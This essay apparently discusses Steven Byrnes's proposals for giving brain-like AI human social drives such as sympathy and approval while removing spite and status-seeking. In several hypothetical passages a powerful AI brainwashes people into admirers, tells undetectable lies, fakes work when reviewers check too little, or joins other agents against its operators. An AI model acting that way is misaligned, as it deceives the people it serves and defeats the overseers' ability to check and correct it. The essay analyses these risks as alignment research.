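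Byrnes imagines that a research group has built a brain-like AI that pursues its reward with no concern for people. The programmers ask him what reward function to write instead, and other groups will have similar AIs within a year or two at most. He starts from human drives because some people have good motives, so some reward function must be able to produce them. But he would not copy every human drive, and he names teenage angst, bloodlust and status-seeking as things an AI should probably lack.

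| Human drive | What it makes rewarding | Byrnes's choice for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | A friend's happiness | Use as a starting point |
| Approval Reward | A friend's good opinion | Use as a starting point |
| Schadenfreude Reward | An enemy's suffering | Leave out |
| Provocation Reward | An enemy's anger | Leave out |
| Drive to feel feared | Other people's fear | Sees no use for it |

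### Leaving out spite

Byrnes's simplest way to remove the two enemy rewards is to keep the AI's friend-or-enemy scale, f, positive. In the toy formula R = f × a × v, a hated rival's fury gave Carla a reward of +0.4 because f was −0.8. If f can't fall below 0.1, the same fury gives a reward of 0.1 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.05, so an AI would rather avoid it.

An AI without spite could still have a reason to do harm. Suppose it likes a rival moderately (f = 0.5, a = 0.5), so the rival's misery has a value of −0.25 to it. If sabotaging the rival would win it admiration worth 0.4, the sabotage has a net value of 0.15.

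It might also be slower to stand up to a bully. Byrnes isn't worried about this, because an AI could fight bullies out of sympathy for their victims and a plan to help them. But the sympathy has to be strong. Suppose stopping a bully is worth 1 to each of nine agents, and the first agent to act loses 5. An agent that values the others' gains s times as much as its own gets 1 + 8s − 5 from acting, which is positive only if s is above one half. An angry agent might act without making this calculation. In DeepMind's orchard game, envy led agents to fine those that overpicked.

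It isn't clear that designers can remove spite without side effects. If separate groups of brain cells handle friends and enemies, as Byrnes suspects, it should be easier to copy one group without the other. But in the circuit he proposed in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, one person understands another's feeling by briefly having a version of it, so an AI that lacked a major human emotion might misread people who have it. He allows that an AI might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. One commenter doubted that responses to friends and enemies can be separated, because whatever leads a system to form allies probably also leads it to form adversaries. Neither has direct evidence.

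### Why Byrnes wants approval at all

Byrnes argues that an AI that cared only about people's happiness would be no safer than one that cared what they thought of it. A powerful AI driven by sympathy alone, he writes, might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, because that would maximise pleasure. He calls such behaviour ruthless, meaning that the AI pursues one outcome and treats everything else as a means or an obstacle.

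Approval Reward has the opposite effect. A person who wants her friends' good opinion comes to take pride in being honest, respecting other people's choices and following norms. These desires concern how she acts now, and they can stop her from taking a shortcut to a goal she cares about. Byrnes thinks the same circuits produce both rewards, so a designer who copied Sympathy Reward would tend to get Approval Reward too.

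The two rewards still have to be balanced. Strong enough sympathy overwhelms everything else, and weak enough sympathy has no effect. Byrnes infers that some range in between would work, but says he doesn't know where it is.

His argument assumes that approval makes people follow norms. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* independently supports part of this. It argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and so started the spread of norms from person to person. This would hold whether the pleasure of approval is inborn or learned.

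Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a different possibility, that people have psychological mechanisms specifically for norms. These mechanisms lead people to absorb local rules, follow them and punish those who break them. If that is right, an AI with Approval Reward alone might strongly want people to like it and still be poor at absorbing their rules. Either way, approval passes on whatever norms the admired people have, including bad ones.

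### Could a powerful AI manufacture its admirers?

Byrnes presents his main objections as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist, both of whom express his own views. The pessimist points out that a very powerful AI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into being its fans. It could then alter their brains so that they felt more adulation than any human can now.

The reply depends on the difference between wanting approval later and imagining it now. Byrnes's earlier post, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (IDA is a training method that he thinks would not work well), describes Alex, who admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh as he is now, appalled by the trick. The plan feels bad, so Alex drops it, or at least has a reason to. An AI that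 judged its plans this way would reject brainwashing because the people it admires, as they are now, would hate the idea.

An imagined judge can drift, however, and a commenter asked what would correct it if its approval stopped matching what is actually good. Byrnes's pessimist adds that people tend to start thinking and behaving badly when they have no social contact or hold unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had plenty of power for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble, though one politician is weak evidence. The optimist also hopes that designers could adjust an AI's need for real contact, but the pessimist doubts it.

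### Could approval restrain an AI that nobody can catch?

When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. This deters him because he could be caught. A far more capable AI could think of lies that nobody would ever discover. The pessimist concludes that the desire for approval leads people of comparable power to cooperate somewhat, because they can catch and shame one another, but that it would not make a vastly superior AI nice to anyone.

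Byrnes noticed that he dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right. He takes this as a sign that he cares more about being honest than about his reputation. He distinguishes this motive from fear of detection, because an AI that behaved well only out of fear would misbehave once it had a plan that couldn't fail.

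Byrnes concludes that some motives survive extreme differences in power, but only if the pride forms in the right way. Suppose Bob becomes a proud wine expert. He may have become one because his friends and heroes admire wine experts, which Byrnes calls the "person-first" route. Or he may love wine, come to admire others who love it, and then feel proud of being like them, which is the "desire-first" route.

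Byrnes thinks the person-first route would give an AI something close to an ordinary status drive, with a willingness to lie and cheat for approval. An AI rewarded by Hugh's reactions learns what pleases Hugh, and seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. For the desire-first route, he would give the AI an inborn dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding things. He hopes this AI, which he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", would then admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and would take pride in doing the same.

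If he is right, designers could keep the pride and remove most of the status-seeking. An AI motivated by pride would behave differently from one that seeks status when offered admiration for a wrong answer or scorn for a right one. But his main evidence is his own temperament, and he admits that the route looks convoluted and that he is still unsure how one step works in the brain.

His favourite use for such an AI is studying the danger from other AIs and telling people what it finds. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but adds that every other plan he can think of seems worse. He is pessimistic partly because people might not believe the AI. He also says the work is far short of a finished plan with tests for each assumption.

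### Human drives in other bodies and at other speeds

Human social drives have always developed in a human body and culture, at human speed. Byrnes warns that the same drives may lead to different behaviour in a machine. Its detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a person might miss some people, whom the machine would then treat as we treat bacteria. The detectors might also respond to teddy bears, and the machine would then spend resources on the bears' welfare.

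Unlike parents, designers can choose whom the AI admires. Byrnes suggests doing this with software that recognises particular people on video. He mostly considers one powerful AI and the people around it, but in a population this choice would also determine who competes with whom. If the agents admire only people, they may ignore one another's opinions and compete for human attention, which is limited. A supervisor who spends 40 hours a week reviewing 1,000 agents has 2.4 minutes a week for each.

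If approval from other agents counts too, it is easier to get, but it may drift away from what people value. A commenter on the March post raised this worry about an AI that took its approval from its own copies collectively. Differences in speed would make the problem worse. To a mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, a human reply that takes one minute would seem to take almost 17 hours. Agents running at the same speed as the AI could praise it hundreds of times while it waited, so it might learn what earns approval mostly from them.

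Byrnes describes a related dilemma about whether the AI should keep learning from people's reactions. If it does, new technology will eventually give it ways to get a good reaction without deserving one. If it stops, its old lessons will lose their meaning as the world and its own ideas change. He leans towards letting it keep learning, since people already live with the first problem.

He responds to the broader worry partly by suggesting that designers analyse each human drive before using it, instead of copying it slavishly. He still sees an advantage in staying near a human template, because people know a lot about how human drives go wrong. An AI that only studies and advises would also meet fewer unfamiliar situations at first than one that acts on its own.

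### Shaping the contest instead

Designers could instead accept that some agents will want rank, and then change how agents earn it. The evidence for this approach comes from people, animals and simple models, and it is stronger for some changes than for others.

Designers could base rank on work that others can check. Discussing human careers under his March post, Byrnes agreed that fields reward merit more when quality is easy to judge. He thinks mathematics has kept its cranks out and that glamorous fields attract more grifters. These views are impressions rather than measured findings. The commenter who raised the subject suggested that easy judging has a drawback, since it may draw the most gifted people to mathematics and away from philosophy or long-term strategy. Byrnes thought this was part of the reason they chose mathematics, along with their enjoyment of it. Agents that wanted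 rank might likewise crowd into the tasks with the clearest scores.

Reviewers needn't check everything. Suppose a contribution earns 1 unit of standing, a real one costs 0.6 units of effort and a fake one costs 0.1. Real work then brings a net 0.4. If reviewers check a fraction q of contributions, and an agent gets no credit and loses F units of standing for each fake they find, faking brings:

(1 − q) − 0.1 − qF

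Agents do better by doing real work when q, the share of contributions that reviewers check, is greater than 0.5/(1 + F), where F is the penalty. With no penalty, reviewers have to check more than half the contributions, but with a penalty of 4 they need to check only a little over a tenth. Checking so few works only if agents can't discard their identities, because the penalty doesn't deter an agent that can abandon its record and start again as a new copy.

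Blocking sabotage has the best experimental support, because students in the decoding experiment by Charness and colleagues worked less once sabotage was possible. To block it while still letting agents fix one another's mistakes, designers can have a third agent decide whether to accept the changes an agent proposes to a rival's work. This wouldn't stop an agent from spreading false reports about a rival.

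The argument for many separate status ladders depends mostly on the contest model, which supports them only when agents' effort is of little use to others and agents can't easily sabotage one another.

Observations of foragers support letting groups restrain bullies, but success depends on the group's combined strength relative to the bully's. Suppose each side's chance of winning a confrontation is its share of the total strength, and ordinary agents have a strength of 1. One agent facing a bully with a strength of 3 has a 25% chance, and four acting together have 57%. If the bully copies itself until its strength is 30, nine agents together have only 23%. Like approval, levelling therefore needs agents of roughly similar power. Agents that can unite against a bully could also unite against their operators.

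### What rival developers would keep

Byrnes writes that most groups working towards brain-like AI, including his own institute, seem strongly committed to publishing their ideas and code promptly. He also expects most of these developers to dismiss the risk of human extinction. A commenter on the March post warned that if a design is safe only because its makers limited its intelligence, somebody will copy it and remove the limit. Someone who copied a design could alter its reward function just as easily.

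Byrnes's idea has one commercial advantage, which is that people easily understand an AI with human-like social instincts. He says he has sometimes won over even people who want AI to develop faster. Developers might therefore adopt the idea for its appeal, as long as they gave up little by doing so.

Designers would have no strong reason to keep the useful part of the status motive. Byrnes has argued that a perfect planner could get every selfish benefit of Approval Reward, such as allies, by acting as if it cared whenever that helped. On his account, people have the drive partly because they plan badly, especially when young. If he is right, a capable AI without the drive would perform as well as one with it, and might win some contracts that an honest AI would lose. Developers might also bring rivalry back by accident if they keep the reward functions whose agents beat the others, because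 that selection favours social comparison.

Some of the changes to the contest would last better than others. A developer loses output when its agents sabotage one another, so it has its own reason to stop them, but it has no such reason to protect a competitor's agents. Checks should last where customers can tell good work from bad, but elsewhere a developer could save money by skipping them. Developers would be under pressure to give up separate ladders whenever extra effort earned money. Limits on copying seem the least likely to last, since a developer can get more work done cheaply by copying its best agents.

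### What removing the motive would cost

A designer might find this too delicate and leave out approval and comparison. The agents could still learn to want rank if it kept bringing them other rewards, so she would also have to change the contest so that rank no longer brought those rewards.

Agents without a status motive would probably work almost as hard. Rankings and awards can motivate people, but a designer can reward a machine directly for doing the task. An agent could also learn what is possible from its neighbours' results without minding that they did better. Teaching might suffer more. If human experts share what they know partly in return for deference, expert agents that didn't care about deference would need some other reason to help beginners.

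A reader suspected that people choose which questions to work on partly by subconsciously calculating status, and asked Byrnes how an AI without status motives would choose. Byrnes answered that the AI should enjoy the work, have principles it takes pride in, and have long-term goals, such as a good future. Such an AI could choose its work without wanting rank, but its pride would come from Approval Reward.

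The biggest drawback of building an AI with no wish for anyone's good opinion would be the loss of restraint. This hardly matters for a robot that only has to get through a door, because people can limit what it does. But a very powerful AI without that wish would lack the only source of pride and norm-following that Byrnes thinks he knows how to build, though he isn't confident that it would hold.

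A designer who changed the status motive in an emulation would be changing a particular person. If Byrnes is right that one reward makes people want to have status, get credit and live up to norms, an emulated surgeon who no longer cared about her standing might also stop caring whether her patients thought she had treated them well.
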